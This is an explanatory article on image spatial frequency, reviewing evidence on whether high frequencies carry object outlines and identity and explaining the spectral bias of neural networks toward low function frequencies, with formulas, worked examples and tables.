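# High-Frequency Image Content, Object Structure and the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks

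## What are the high frequencies of an image?

The image frequency, or spatial frequency, of a pattern is the number of cycles of light and dark it completes across a picture. A sky that fades from pale to deep blue changes gradually and has low image frequencies. Grass, brickwork, small print and the sharp line of a roof against the sky all add high frequencies. Digital pictures contain both, and engineers separate them to compress, sharpen or clean up photographs. Machine-learning researchers use the same separation to study which information in an image neural networks use and which they miss.

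A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A classifier is a network that takes in an image and returns a label such as "cat". A generative model learns what its training images look like as a group. It can produce new images, and many can also compute a likelihood, a score for how probable a given image is. Both kinds usually learn by gradient descent. A program measures the network's error on some examples, works out which way to change each parameter to reduce the error, moves every parameter a small step that way, and repeats.

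*Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (Cai and Li, 2022) combines three claims about high frequencies. Its aim is to help models recognise out-of-distribution (OOD) images, which come from a different source or belong to different classes than the training data. A generative model should assign lower likelihoods to OOD images than to images like those it was trained on, but often it doesn't. For example, a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel-wide colour photographs of animals and vehicles, can assign higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to CIFAR-10 images.

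They describe high frequencies as "object contours and semantic details" and low frequencies as the background. A contour is the boundary of an object, and semantic details are those that reveal what the object is. They argue that generative models rely too much on the background, so an unfamiliar object on a familiar sort of background passes as normal. To correct this, they give the model a high-frequency copy of each image as an extra input channel beside red, green and blue. This channel is meant to make the model rely more on the object and so get better at detecting unfamiliar images.

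One of these claims can be true while another is false. High frequencies might carry outlines while networks already use them heavily, and an extra channel might help for reasons unrelated to outlines. Equating background with low frequency is also an assumption. In a photo of a smooth white vase in front of a gravel path, the background has more high-frequency content than the object. Later writers have extended the complaint about background to networks in general. *FGD2HF* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel of an image with a class), attributes to neural networks a general "spectral bias toward low-frequency information". The theory behind that phrase concerns function frequency, which is how rapidly a network's output changes as its input changes, rather than image frequency.

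### An image as a sum of waves

A greyscale image is a grid of brightness values. Fourier analysis rewrites the grid as a sum of sinusoids, smooth waves that in two dimensions look like ocean swell seen from above. Fleet and Jepson (2005), in *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, describe this as a change of basis, in effect a rotation of the coordinates. The change loses no information, so a program can convert the pixels to waves and back exactly.

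For an image $I$ that is $N$ pixels wide and $N$ pixels high, the discrete Fourier transform is

$$F(u,v)=\sum_{x=0}^{N-1}\sum_{y=0}^{N-1} I(x,y)\,e^{-2\pi i\,(ux+vy)/N}$$

where $u$ and $v$ count the cycles that a wave completes across the width and down the height. The exponential is shorthand for a cosine and a sine. For each pair $(u,v)$ the formula multiplies the image by the wave, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products. If the image brightens and darkens in step with the wave, the products pile up into a large total; if not, they mostly cancel.

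Each total is a complex number. Its size is the amplitude, or strength, of the wave, and its angle is the phase, which gives the position of the crests. The squared amplitude is the power, or energy, at that frequency. By Parseval's theorem, the energies of all the waves add up to the sum of the squared pixel values, apart from a constant factor, so it makes sense to talk about the share of an image's energy at high frequencies.

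Amplitude and phase describe different properties of an image. Shifting an image sideways, so that whatever leaves one side re-enters at the other, changes the phases but none of the amplitudes. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (Torralba and Weiss, 2026) describes fractal noise as an image with random phases and a power spectrum that falls steadily with frequency. A photograph's power spectrum falls in much the same way, but fractal noise looks nothing like a photograph.

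An edge has no single frequency. In an image of four black and four white vertical stripes, for example, the strongest wave completes four cycles across the picture, but a smooth wave cannot make a sharp border. The stripes also need a wave of 12 cycles at a third of the strength, one of 20 cycles at a fifth, one of 28 at a seventh, and so on up to the finest wave the grid can hold, with phases that align them all at the borders. *Fourier Image Analysis*, part of a signal-processing textbook, makes the same point about edges in general and concludes that the information in an image is not in the frequency domain, so people who design image filters should think about smoothing and edge enhancement instead. This fits poorly with Cai and Li's statement that classic signal processing established the link between high frequencies and semantic content, for which they cite a practical guide to wavelet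 analysis, a textbook on the Fourier transform and a history of the fast algorithm for computing it.

### Cycles per image and cycles per pixel

People usually draw the transform as a square map, the Fourier plane, with zero frequency at the centre. The central point holds the image's average brightness. Distance from the centre gives a wave's frequency and the angle gives its direction, so the wave with $u=3$ and $v=4$ lies five steps out and completes five cycles per image width in that direction.

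That count is in cycles per image. Dividing it by the width in pixels gives cycles per pixel, which has a ceiling. The fastest pattern a row of pixels can show alternates one light pixel with one dark pixel, a full cycle every two pixels, or 0.5 cycles per pixel. Engineers call this the Nyquist limit. Finer detail in the scene either vanishes from the picture or turns up falsely as a coarser pattern. (Diagonal waves can reach the limit in both directions at once, so the corners of the Fourier plane extend to about 0.71.)

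The Nyquist limit is 16 cycles per image for a CIFAR-10 picture, 112 for the 224-pixel images that many larger networks use, and 128 for a 256-pixel image. A cutoff of 8 cycles per image is therefore half the limit in CIFAR-10 but only a fourteenth of it at 224 pixels, so two papers can use "high frequency" for patterns of very different size relative to the object. The outline of a dog that fills the frame has the same frequencies in cycles per image however many pixels the camera records, but in cycles per pixel it shifts to lower frequencies as the pixel count grows.

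### Three ways to split an image

The most literal way to separate high frequencies from low ones is a hard cutoff. A program takes the Fourier transform, sets every wave beyond a chosen radius to zero, and transforms back. This gives the low-frequency component, and subtracting it from the original leaves the high-frequency component. Torralba and Weiss use this kind of blur, called an ideal low-pass filter, in their analysis. The cutoff is exact, but its abruptness leaves faint ripples alongside sharp borders in the picture.

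A finer version cuts the Fourier plane into rings. In *Beyond Compression*, Kitessa and Zhao (2026) use 12 rings to test which frequencies can be read out of the internal features of pretrained vision models. They turn each image to greyscale and multiply it by a Hann window, which fades the picture to zero at its margins. Without the fading, a bright left side and a dark right side would count as an edge, because the discrete transform treats an image as a tile that repeats forever. They then discard the average brightness, which would otherwise dominate the total energy, and compute each ring's share of the remaining energy. Each ring's outer radius is a constant multiple of its inner radius, about 1.5 for a 224-pixel image, so the outer rings are much wider than the inner ones and still collect enough energy to measure.

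Cai and Li's extra channel comes from a different operation, the high-pass residual. With $g$ for the greyscale image, it is

$$x_H = g - \mathrm{blur}(g)$$

The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, with weights that follow a Gaussian (bell curve) of width $\sigma$. The residual is the original image minus the blurred one. It is zero in flat regions, where each pixel equals its neighbourhood's average, and shows a line near an abrupt change, where the two differ. Object contours, texture such as fur or gravel, and camera noise all produce a residual in the same way.

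A blur multiplies each wave in an image by a factor that depends on the wave's frequency. Fleet and Jepson give the example of a blur along one row with weights of a quarter, a half and a quarter, which multiplies a wave that advances by an angle $\omega$ per pixel by $(1+\cos\omega)/2$. The factor is 1 for constant brightness, one half at 0.25 cycles per pixel and 0 at the Nyquist limit, so the residual keeps none, half and all of the wave at those frequencies. Because this share rises gradually, the residual has no sharp cutoff, and the nearest equivalent is the frequency at which it keeps half the wave. For a Gaussian blur with $\sigma$ of one pixel, that frequency is about 0.19 cycles per pixel, or 6 cycles across a CIFAR-10 picture and 42 across a 224-pixel one. Cai and Li average over a neighbourhood of 5 by 5 pixels for one of their models and use a wider Gaussian for larger neighbourhoods.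 They also tried versions of the extra channel based on Fourier and wavelet transforms. Their method also discards colour, a step unrelated to frequency.

Block transforms separate low from high frequencies within small regions of an image. JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and uses the discrete cosine transform to describe each block as a weighted sum of 64 cosine patterns, from uniform grey to a fine checkerboard. The weights, called coefficients, show which blocks contain fine detail, whereas each coefficient of the full Fourier transform describes a wave that spans the whole image.

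The simplest wavelet, the Haar wavelet, works on 2-by-2 blocks of pixels. For pixels $a, b$ in the top row and $c, d$ below, it computes a low-frequency value $(a+b+c+d)/2$ and three high-frequency values: top minus bottom, left minus right, and one diagonal minus the other, each also halved. Researchers label the four sets of values LL, LH, HL and HH. Suppose a vertical edge runs through the block, with 100 in both left pixels and 200 in both right ones. The low-frequency value is 300, the left-right difference is −100, and the others are zero. Measured by squared values, 90% of the block's energy is low-frequency and 10% is high-frequency, although the edge is the only thing in the block. If an average brightness of 150 is first subtracted from every pixel, the low-frequency value becomes zero and all of the block's energy is high-frequency.

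### Where the energy lies

In ordinary photographs, low-frequency waves have larger amplitudes than high-frequency ones. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties of cortical cells*, measured this in six photographs of scenes in England and Greece without buildings or roads, scanned at 256 by 256 pixels. Amplitude fell roughly in proportion to $1/f$, where $f$ is frequency, so power fell roughly as $1/f^2$. At that rate, a wave of 64 cycles per picture has about one thirty-second of the amplitude of a wave of 2 cycles per picture, and about a thousandth of its power. The rule holds only on average, and the paper lists a field of grass and the night sky as exceptions.

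Other image collections show the same decline. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) found a power-law slope close to −2 over more than a tenfold range of frequency in 128-pixel patches from the van Hateren photographs. Torralba and Weiss show that average power also falls with frequency in CIFAR-10.

Each high-frequency wave is weak, but there are so many of them that low frequencies don't hold nearly all the energy. The band from 64 to 128 cycles covers about a thousand times as much of the Fourier plane as the band from 2 to 4, which cancels the thousandfold drop in power. Field pointed out that a $1/f^2$ spectrum therefore puts equal energy into every octave, or doubling of frequency. When he added up the energy by octave in his six pictures, no band held consistently more than the others. If the seven octaves between 1 and 128 cycles hold equal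 energy, a cutoff at 64 cycles leaves about 14% of the energy on the high side, and a cutoff at 8 cycles leaves more than half.

Measurements on present-day datasets give much smaller high-frequency shares. Yang and colleagues applied one level of the Haar transform to an example photograph, squared the coefficients and added them up. The low-frequency band held 98.65% of the total and the three high-frequency bands together 1.35%. Averages over whole datasets were similar:

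| Dataset | Low-frequency share | High-frequency share |
|---|---|---|
| SBD (everyday objects) | 98.68% | 1.315% |
| ADE20K (indoor and outdoor scenes) | 99.08% | 0.922% |
| Cityscapes (streets) | 99.83% | 0.173% |

A one-level Haar split divides the image at around 0.25 cycles per pixel, so its high bands correspond roughly to the top octave, where Field's rule would put about 14% of the energy. Average brightness probably explains much of the gap, because a sum of squares counts it as low-frequency energy unless it is subtracted first. If pixel values average 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.25, the average makes up about three quarters of the sum, and the top octave's share shrinks from 14% to about 3%. Lens blur and JPEG compression also weaken the finest detail, whereas Field corrected his spectra for the blur of his camera and film.

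Yang and colleagues add that a component's energy does not establish its importance for segmentation. Energy can matter a great deal for training, however. By Parseval's theorem, a model trained to minimise squared pixel error could omit every high-frequency coefficient of that example photograph, whatever those coefficients depict, and its error would be only 1.35% of the photograph's energy.

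## Do high frequencies carry the outlines and identity of objects?

Cai and Li's method assumes that high frequencies carry both the outline and the identity of an object. Every sharp contour does leave some trace in the high frequencies, but decades of earlier work by engineers and vision scientists only partly supports the assumption.

### The sources behind the claim

Cai and Li cite three classic works in support, but none of them measures which frequencies let a person or a machine recognise an object. Torrence and Compo wrote a guide to wavelets for meteorologists, who use them to follow cycles in weather and climate records. Bracewell's textbook teaches the mathematics of the Fourier transform. Heideman, Johnson and Burrus traced the fast algorithm for computing that transform back to Carl Friedrich Gauss. Cai and Li also cite this history for the rule that ties the width of their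 blur to the size of its pixel neighbourhood.

The idea had appeared a little earlier in work on image translation, in which a network redraws one photograph in the style of another. In *Frequency Domain Image Translation*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained such a network to keep the source photograph's high frequencies, which they describe as capturing "object structure akin to the identity". The method preserved the source's identity in their tests on five datasets. This is expected if the fine lines stay in place, but it doesn't show that low frequencies lack information about identity.

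*Frequency Domain Decomposition Translation for Enhanced Medical Image Translation Using GANs* (2023) applies the same idea to medical images. *FIT* (2023), a method for adapting object detectors to new kinds of pictures, makes the looser claim that the middle and high frequencies together "largely capture the semantic information". Including the middle frequencies changes the claim considerably, because much of the classic evidence concerns that range.

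### What a high-pass residual keeps

A row of four pixels of brightness 10 followed by four of brightness 200 illustrates the high-pass residual, computed here as each pixel's brightness minus the average of itself and its two neighbours. The last dark pixel has an average of 73.3 and a residual of −63.3. The first light pixel has an average of 136.7 and a residual of +63.3. Everywhere else the pixel equals its average, so the residual is zero. The table gives the same calculation for three other rows, each continuing in the same way beyond the pixels shown.

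| Row | Brightness | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp edge | 10, 10, 10, 10, 200, 200, 200, 200 | 0, 0, 0, −63.3, +63.3, 0, 0, 0 |
| Smooth shading | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 0 throughout |
| Fine texture | 105, 95, 105, 95, 105, 95, 105, 95 | +6.7 and −6.7 in turn |
| Soft edge | 10, 10, 20, 30, and so on to 190, 200, 200 | −3.3 at the foot, +3.3 at the top, 0 between |

Taking the residual removes shading, as Cai and Li intend, but it strengthens the texture from 5 to 6.7, because both neighbours of a light pixel are dark and pull the local average below the texture's mean. Each textured pixel contributes little, but texture covers many more pixels than an edge does. The squared residuals of the sharp edge add up to about 8,000, and about 180 pixels of this faint texture reach the same total. In a 224-pixel row, a texture that varies by 5 either way can therefore contribute more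 energy to the residual than a border between near-black and light grey.

The soft edge has the same height as the sharp one but spreads the change over 19 steps, as an out-of-focus outline might. With a three-pixel average, its residual is half that of the texture. With a 21-pixel average, the residual at the foot of the soft edge is about −26, compared with about 4.8 for the texture. But a 21-pixel average also leaves in the residual half the amplitude of a wave of about 6 cycles per 224-pixel image, which few people would call a high frequency. Cai and Li note that the size of the blur controls a trade-off between larger structures and texture detail. A residual that captures soft outlines also contains much of what other authors call low frequency.

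### Edges at several scales

The classic account of edge detection doesn't rely on the highest frequencies. In *Theory of Edge Detection*, Marr and Hildreth (1980) observed that brightness changes in natural images occur over a wide range of scales, so no single filter suits them all. Their method first blurs the image with a Gaussian. It then applies the Laplacian, which adds the second derivatives of brightness in the horizontal and vertical directions, and marks the places where the result passes through zero. At an edge the brightness climbs slowly, then steeply, then slowly again, so the second derivative is positive before the steepest point and negative after it. Marr and Hildreth called the point where the sign changes a zero-crossing.

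The three-pixel residual is a close relative of this filter. It equals minus one third of the second difference, which is the second derivative for a row of pixels, and the jump from −63.3 to +63.3 is a zero-crossing at the step. It lacks the blur beforehand, however. The blur removes the fastest waves and the Laplacian suppresses the slowest, so the combined filter passes a band about 1.75 octaves wide. Marr and Hildreth argued that the Laplacian had been of little use to earlier programmers partly because they applied it without such a limit. (They cite Bracewell's textbook too, for the theorem that a filter can't be narrow in space and in frequency at once.)

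In one example, they ran three filters over the same picture, with central regions 6, 12 and 24 pixels wide. These filters respond most strongly at about 0.11, 0.05 and 0.03 cycles per pixel. All three values are below the halfway point of the one-pixel Gaussian residual (0.19) and further below the one-level Haar split (0.25), so much of the edge information in the classic theory would fall on the low side of that split.

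Marr and Hildreth then compared filters of neighbouring sizes. They took zero-crossings at the same position and orientation in several of these filters to indicate a single physical cause. If the filters disagree, the cause is probably either two thin features that the larger filter averages together or a shadow lying across some other change. This comparison needs at least two separate frequency bands, so a program that uses only the finest band can't use it to tell a lasting border from a fleck of surface detail.

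Even a reliable edge may not be an object's outline. "Theory of Edge Detection" (Marr and Hildreth, 1980) lists causes of edges that include changes in illumination, in a surface's distance or orientation, and in how much light the surface reflects. The shadow of a fence and a zebra's stripes therefore both produce edges. The method's output, called the raw primal sketch, is a list of edge segments, bars, blobs and end points, each with a position, an orientation and a contrast. The list contains no objects, and the theory leaves open how later stages would identify them.

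### Why an edge spans all frequencies

A white bar that fills half the width of a black picture is a square wave, like a row of black and white stripes. Its components have 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on cycles per image, and the component with $k$ cycles has amplitude proportional to $1/k$ and energy proportional to $1/k^2$. Over odd $k$, the terms $1/k^2$ add up to $\pi^2/8$, so the 1-cycle component holds about 81% of the bar's energy, leaving out average brightness. The next three components hold 9%, 3.2% and 1.7%, which leaves about 5% above a cutoff of 8 cycles per image.

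The four waves below the cutoff are enough to draw a recognisable bar, though with rounded corners and some ripple. They also put its borders in the right place, because each wave passes through its middle value there. In a clean picture, then, the low frequencies locate this outline, and the high frequencies sharpen it by making the borders steep. In a cluttered or noisy picture, the high frequencies also help locate the borders, because the apparent position of a gentle slope is easier to shift than that of a steep one.

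The agreement among the waves at the border is what makes it an edge. Morrone and Owens (1987), in *Feature detection from local energy*, proposed that edges, bars and shadows all occur where the phases of an image's waves agree best, and that the shared phase determines the type of feature. They measured the agreement with a quantity called phase congruency:

$$PC(x)=\max_{\phi}\frac{\sum_n A_n\cos\left(\phi_n(x)-\phi\right)}{\sum_n A_n}$$

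Here $A_n$ is the amplitude of wave $n$, $\phi_n(x)$ is the point in that wave's cycle at position $x$, and $\phi$ is the angle that fits the waves best. The value is 1 when all the waves are at the same point in their cycles and falls towards 0 as those points spread out. At the border of the white bar, every wave is starting to rise, so the value is 1. At the centre of the bar, the waves alternate between a crest and a trough, so the value for the first four waves is $(1-\tfrac13+\tfrac15-\tfrac17)/(1+\tfrac13+\tfrac15+\tfrac17)$, or about 0.43. It falls further as higher-frequency waves are added.

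*Image Features from Phase Congruency* (Kovesi, 1999) illustrates the role of phase with a striped pattern made of waves whose amplitudes stay fixed. Shifting the waves' common phase by a quarter of a cycle gradually turns the pattern's step edges into thin lines. The amount of high-frequency energy doesn't change, so measuring energy alone isn't enough to tell a step edge from a line.

Kovesi also pointed out that phase agreement is informative only over a wide range of frequencies, because a single wave always agrees with itself and scores 1 everywhere. He did, however, recommend high-pass filtering over blurring for examining an image at different scales, because removing low frequencies changes how prominent a feature is without making its position less accurate. Phase congruency ignores contrast, so it gives faint camera noise the same weight as a strong border. Kovesi had to estimate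 the noise level and subtract its influence.

### Phase and recognisable pictures

The best-known evidence on what makes a picture recognisable comes from separating the amplitudes and phases of its Fourier transform. In *The Importance of Phase in Signals*, Oppenheim and Lim (1981) set every amplitude in a photograph's transform to one, kept the phases and transformed back. Many features of the original remained identifiable. Those features were lost when they kept the amplitudes and set the phases to zero. When they combined the phases of one photograph with the amplitudes of another, the result looked like the photograph that had supplied the phases. Similarly, Braun, Wichmann and Gegenfurtner (2002), in *Phase information in the recognition of natural images*, describe how combining a flower's amplitudes with a tank's phases usually produces an image that looks like a tank.

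Phase-only pictures seem at first to support the idea that high frequencies carry the outlines and identity of objects. *Phase in Speech and Pictures* (Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues, 1979) noted that a phase-only picture often looks like a high-pass filtered copy of the original with noise added. This is because setting all amplitudes to one weakens the low frequencies relative to the high ones, since the low frequencies start out strongest. In a 256 × 256-pixel image with equal energy in each octave, frequencies of up to 8 cycles per image hold roughly 40% of the energy, but only about 0.3% once all amplitudes are equal. Lines and edges therefore stand out in their original positions, and the picture is still recognisable with very little energy in the low frequencies.

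Oppenheim and Lim didn't accept this as the whole explanation. They gave counterexamples, including any picture whose phases are all zero, for which the phase-only version is a single bright dot. In another test, they replaced the amplitudes with an average from five unrelated pictures, which restores the usual decline towards high frequencies. The photograph stayed just as easy to make out and looked more natural, without the noisy appearance. Phase therefore matters in these experiments whether or not the high frequencies are boosted. The swapped pictures support the same conclusion, since their amplitudes also come from an ordinary photograph.

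A further result in the same paper makes it harder to assign an image's content to one component. For an image of finite size that meets a mild condition on symmetry, the phases alone determine everything except the overall contrast. Oppenheim and Lim used this to recover a picture of 128 by 128 pixels. Their program started from the phase-only version and alternated between setting everything outside the known frame to zero and restoring the correct phases. After 50 rounds the result was visually indistinguishable from the original. The discarded amplitudes could therefore be recovered from the phases, which came from every frequency, low and high.

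In *A Demonstration of the Visual Importance and Flexibility of Spatial-Frequency Amplitude*, Piotrowski and Campbell (1982) manipulated the Fourier transforms of images of common objects. Viewers could still recognise the objects when very few phase relationships remained among the waves, which suggests that people tolerate a great loss of precision in the phases. However, certain other phase relationships hindered recognition or prevented it completely.

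### What people recognise in coarse and fine detail

Hybrid images test the frequency bands directly. In *Hybrid images*, Oliva, Torralba and Schyns (2006) added the high frequencies of one photograph to a blurred copy of another. In one example, the blur filter falls to half strength at 16 cycles per image and the high-pass filter reaches half strength at 48. Viewers see the high-frequency photograph up close and the blurred one from a few metres away, because the picture takes up a smaller visual angle at a distance and its highest frequencies become too fine for the eye to resolve.

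Both halves of a hybrid image show a recognizable subject. One example looks like a tiger up close and a cheetah from afar, and another changes from a stern woman to an angry man. If only high frequencies carried identity, the distant view would be an unrecognizable blur. Oliva and colleagues do acknowledge that the blobs in the coarse band "lack a precise definition of object shapes and region boundaries", and that the viewer has to group them into an object. That fits the white bar, whose low frequencies put it in the right place but leave its border vague.

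Schyns and Oliva tested which frequency band people use first. They showed viewers hybrids of two scenes, one containing only frequencies below 8 cycles per image and the other only those above 24. Viewers reported the low-frequency scene after 30 milliseconds, but with 150 milliseconds they identified the high-frequency one first. Coarse information on layout seems to come early and to guide the interpretation of detail. When shown hybrid faces for 50 milliseconds, viewers judged emotion from the low frequencies, but used the low and high frequencies equally often to judge whether the face was a man's or a woman's. They didn't notice that the pictures contained two faces.

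This work concluded that people use whichever frequency band suits the task, but some later authors have read more into it than it supports. *Content-Aware Preserving Image Generation* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) cites it as showing that high frequencies are "crucial for object recognition" and that low frequencies contribute layout and context. Low frequencies do convey layout, but viewers named scenes from either band.

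A measurement in the same paper helps explain why ordinary photographs don't force such a choice. Oliva and colleagues split pictures into frequency bands and found that, in a natural image, the edges in one band correlate with those in the bands just above and below it, so the same outline recurs from coarse to fine. The bands of a hybrid instead fall into two unrelated groups. To make a hybrid convincing, its designer has to line up the features of the two photographs so that viewers take leftover edges for shadow or noise.

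The strongest evidence for high frequencies comes from text. Oliva and colleagues found that high-pass filtered letters remain easy to read from quite far away. To hide them from distant viewers, they had to add a text-like pattern at low frequencies, which left the words legible from under a metre but unreadable at about two. They limited this pattern to frequencies up to three cycles per letter, because Solomon and Pelli had found in 1994 that noise at that frequency masks letters most effectively. Three cycles is coarse relative to one letter, about enough to separate the strokes from the gaps, although it amounts to 120 cycles across a line of 40 letters.

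Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, used the same masking idea to find which frequencies people use to recognise whole objects. Fourteen people sorted 1,100 greyscale photographs into 16 categories such as bear, chair and truck. The experimenters had reduced the contrast to 20% and added noise in only one of seven octave-wide bands. For each band they worked out how much noise brought accuracy down to 50%. The less noise this took, the more people relied on that band. The sensitive range was about one octave wide, as earlier studies had found for letters and striped patterns, and typically lay at 28 to 56 cycles per image.

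Whether that range counts as high depends on the cutoff. It is well above the 8-cycle limit of the coarse scenes in the hybrid-image experiments. But on these 224-pixel photographs it corresponds to 0.125 to 0.25 cycles per pixel, which a one-level Haar split puts mostly in the low band. The residual from a one-pixel Gaussian blur reaches half strength at 42 cycles, in the middle of the range people use, so it weakens the lower part of that range and leaves the finer detail above it almost unchanged.

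People don't need this range to recognize objects. A CIFAR-10 picture contains nothing above 16 cycles along its rows or columns, and people can usually still tell what it shows. When finer detail is available, they rely mainly on one octave of it. Subramanian and colleagues tested 76 neural networks the same way and found them sensitive to noise over a band two to four times as wide.

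## Why do neural networks learn low frequencies first?

Researchers often justify adding high-frequency inputs to a network by citing spectral bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to fit low frequencies before high ones. Experiments and theory support this tendency, but it concerns the frequency of the function a network learns, meaning how quickly the output varies with the input. *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) explicitly distinguishes this from the frequency of an image.

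Their example is a classifier that separates handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s. Each picture has 784 pixels, so the input is a point in 784 dimensions, and the output is a single number. If the classifier's function contains strong high frequencies, a small change in the brightness of one pixel can change the output greatly. Image frequency describes how brightness varies between neighbouring pixels in one picture, whereas function frequency describes how the output varies between similar pictures. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) sorts earlier research on convolutional networks by the same distinction.

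### Fitting sums of sine waves

The best-known experiments use a single number as input, so the function can be drawn as a curve. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) trained a network to reproduce the sum of ten sine waves, with 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles between inputs of 0 and 1. The network had six layers of 256 units. Each unit applied the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The researchers trained the network on 200 evenly spaced points for 80,000 steps. Every 100 steps, they took the Fourier transform of its output to measure how much of each wave it had reproduced.

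When all ten waves had the same amplitude, the network fitted the slow ones first. It did the same when the amplitude rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. The fastest wave then contributed a hundred times as much squared error as the slowest, so fitting it first would have reduced the total error much sooner. The amplitudes of the waves therefore don't explain the order in these experiments.

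Rahaman and colleagues also changed a trained network's parameters slightly in random directions. The fast waves in its output lost much more of their amplitude than the slow ones, which suggests that the fast waves depend on a more precise arrangement of parameters.

A full Fourier transform is impractical for inputs with hundreds of dimensions, so researchers used an indirect test for handwritten digits. They added a wave to the correct labels, with a value that depended on the overall magnitude of the picture's pixel values, and trained the network on the result. Slow waves reduced its accuracy on new digits. When the waves were fast, the network learned the true labels before the noise, so its best score hardly changed, and stopping training at the right moment would have avoided most of the damage.

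Xu and colleagues used two other methods and also found that image classifiers learn low frequencies first. In one, they followed the network's output along the single direction in which the images varied most. In the other, they averaged the outputs for similar images to get the low-frequency part, and treated the remainder as the high-frequency part. The error in the low-frequency part fell much sooner than the error in the high-frequency part, both in a small convolutional network and in the larger VGG16, trained on CIFAR-10.

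Some researchers argue that learning low frequencies first helps networks handle new data, because the labels in the datasets they studied mostly follow low function frequencies. Parity, which is whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, is a counterexample. The answer flips whenever any digit changes, and networks learn it badly.

### Why the error shrinks at different speeds

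The standard explanation follows the error through one step of gradient descent. Let $f(x)$ be the network's output, $r_i = f(x_i)-y_i$ its error on training example $i$, and $\theta$ its parameters. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors. With learning rate $\eta$, one step changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\sum_j r_j\,\nabla_\theta f(x_j)$$

where the gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x_j)$ lists how much the output for example $j$ responds to each parameter. If the step is small, the output for example $i$ changes by its own gradient multiplied by $\Delta\theta$, so

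$$\Delta r_i=-\eta\sum_j K(x_i,x_j)\,r_j,\qquad K(x_i,x_j)=\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x_j)$$

The function $K$, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how much correcting the output for one example also changes the output for another. In a very wide network, each parameter moves so little that $K$ barely changes during training, and every step therefore multiplies the list of errors by nearly the same matrix.

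Such a matrix has eigenvectors, which here are patterns of error across the training examples that the multiplication shrinks without changing their shape. For a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$, each step multiplies the error by $1-\eta\lambda$, so after $t$ steps the remaining fraction is

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^t\approx e^{-\eta\lambda t}$$

Patterns that change quickly from one input to the next have small eigenvalues because a correction at one point also pulls the output at nearby points in the same direction. If those points need the opposite correction, the corrections mostly cancel.

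*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (Basri, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) derives the eigenvalues for a two-layer ReLU network with inputs spread evenly around a circle. The eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves. For a wave with $k$ cycles around the circle, the eigenvalue is $1/(\pi^2k^2)$ when $k$ is odd and at least 3, and very close to that for larger even $k$. Learning time therefore grows as $k^2$.

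Suppose $\eta\lambda$ is 0.01 for a wave of one cycle and falls as $1/k^2$ for a wave of $k$ cycles. Reducing the error a hundredfold requires $e^{-\eta\lambda t}=0.01$, or $\eta\lambda t\approx 4.6$, which takes about 460 steps for one cycle and 46,000 for ten.

To check the prediction, Basri and colleagues trained networks on single waves until 5% of the error remained. They also tested inputs spread over an ordinary sphere, where the theory predicts that learning time grows as $k^3$. The measured growth was close in both cases, even for networks much deeper than the one in the theory:

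| Inputs lie on | Predicted learning time | Two-layer network | Deeper networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A circle | $k^2$ | $k^{1.94}$ | $k^{1.94}$ and $k^{2.11}$ |
| A sphere | $k^3$ | $k^{2.87}$ | $k^{3.13}$ |

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, extended the account to any distribution of inputs. They proved that the error along the leading eigenvectors shrinks at a rate set by the eigenvalues if the network is wide enough and has enough examples. Networks can also learn patterns with large eigenvalues from fewer examples and with less width.

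For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in $d+1$ dimensions, a function's degree $k$ takes the place of the number of cycles. When $k$ is much larger than $d$, the eigenvalues are at least of order $k^{-d-1}$, which matches the exponents of 2 and 3 in the table. When $d$ is much larger than $k$, as with images, the bound is of order $d^{-k+1}$. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 input values, so by this estimate the eigenvalue drops by a factor of about ten million from degree 2 to degree 4. In this theory, a network learns the lowest-degree functions of a picture's pixels quickly and makes almost no progress on the rest.

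This theory doesn't always describe real networks, because it applies to wide networks whose kernel hardly changes. Cao and colleagues say their results share the known limitations of that setting. *Spectral methods* (2026), a survey of Fourier-based techniques in machine learning, accepts the kernel explanation only "for certain situations".

The order of learning can also depend on the network's design. Basri and colleagues showed that a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms (constants added inside each unit) can learn a wave of four cycles around the circle but can't represent one of three. Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022), in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, replaced ReLU with a "Hat" function, which rises and then falls back to zero. In a simplified ReLU network, the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues grows as the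 fourth power of the number of units, but with a suitably scaled Hat function it stays bounded. In their experiments with a sum of three sine waves, networks using ReLU or tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, learned the slow waves first, but the Hat network didn't.

### A simple function can read fine detail

None of this theory mentions image frequency. Consider a detector for the finest stripes that a row of pixels can show. It adds the first pixel's brightness, subtracts the second, adds the third, and so on:

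$$f(x)=x_1-x_2+x_3-x_4+\dots$$

The detector outputs 40 for a row of eight pixels that alternate between 105 and 95, and 0 for a row of even grey. It responds to a single image frequency, the Nyquist limit. But it is a linear function of the pixel values, the simplest kind apart from a constant, so its output changes at a constant rate and never oscillates.

The opposite combination is also possible. A function that computes whether a picture's average brightness, rounded to a whole number, is even or odd depends only on the lowest image frequency, but its output flips every time the brightness rises by one. The table gives one question for each combination.

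| | Reads low image frequencies | Reads high image frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| **Low function frequency** | How bright is the picture? | How strong are the finest stripes? |
| **High function frequency** | Is the rounded brightness an even number? | Is the rounded stripe strength an even number? |

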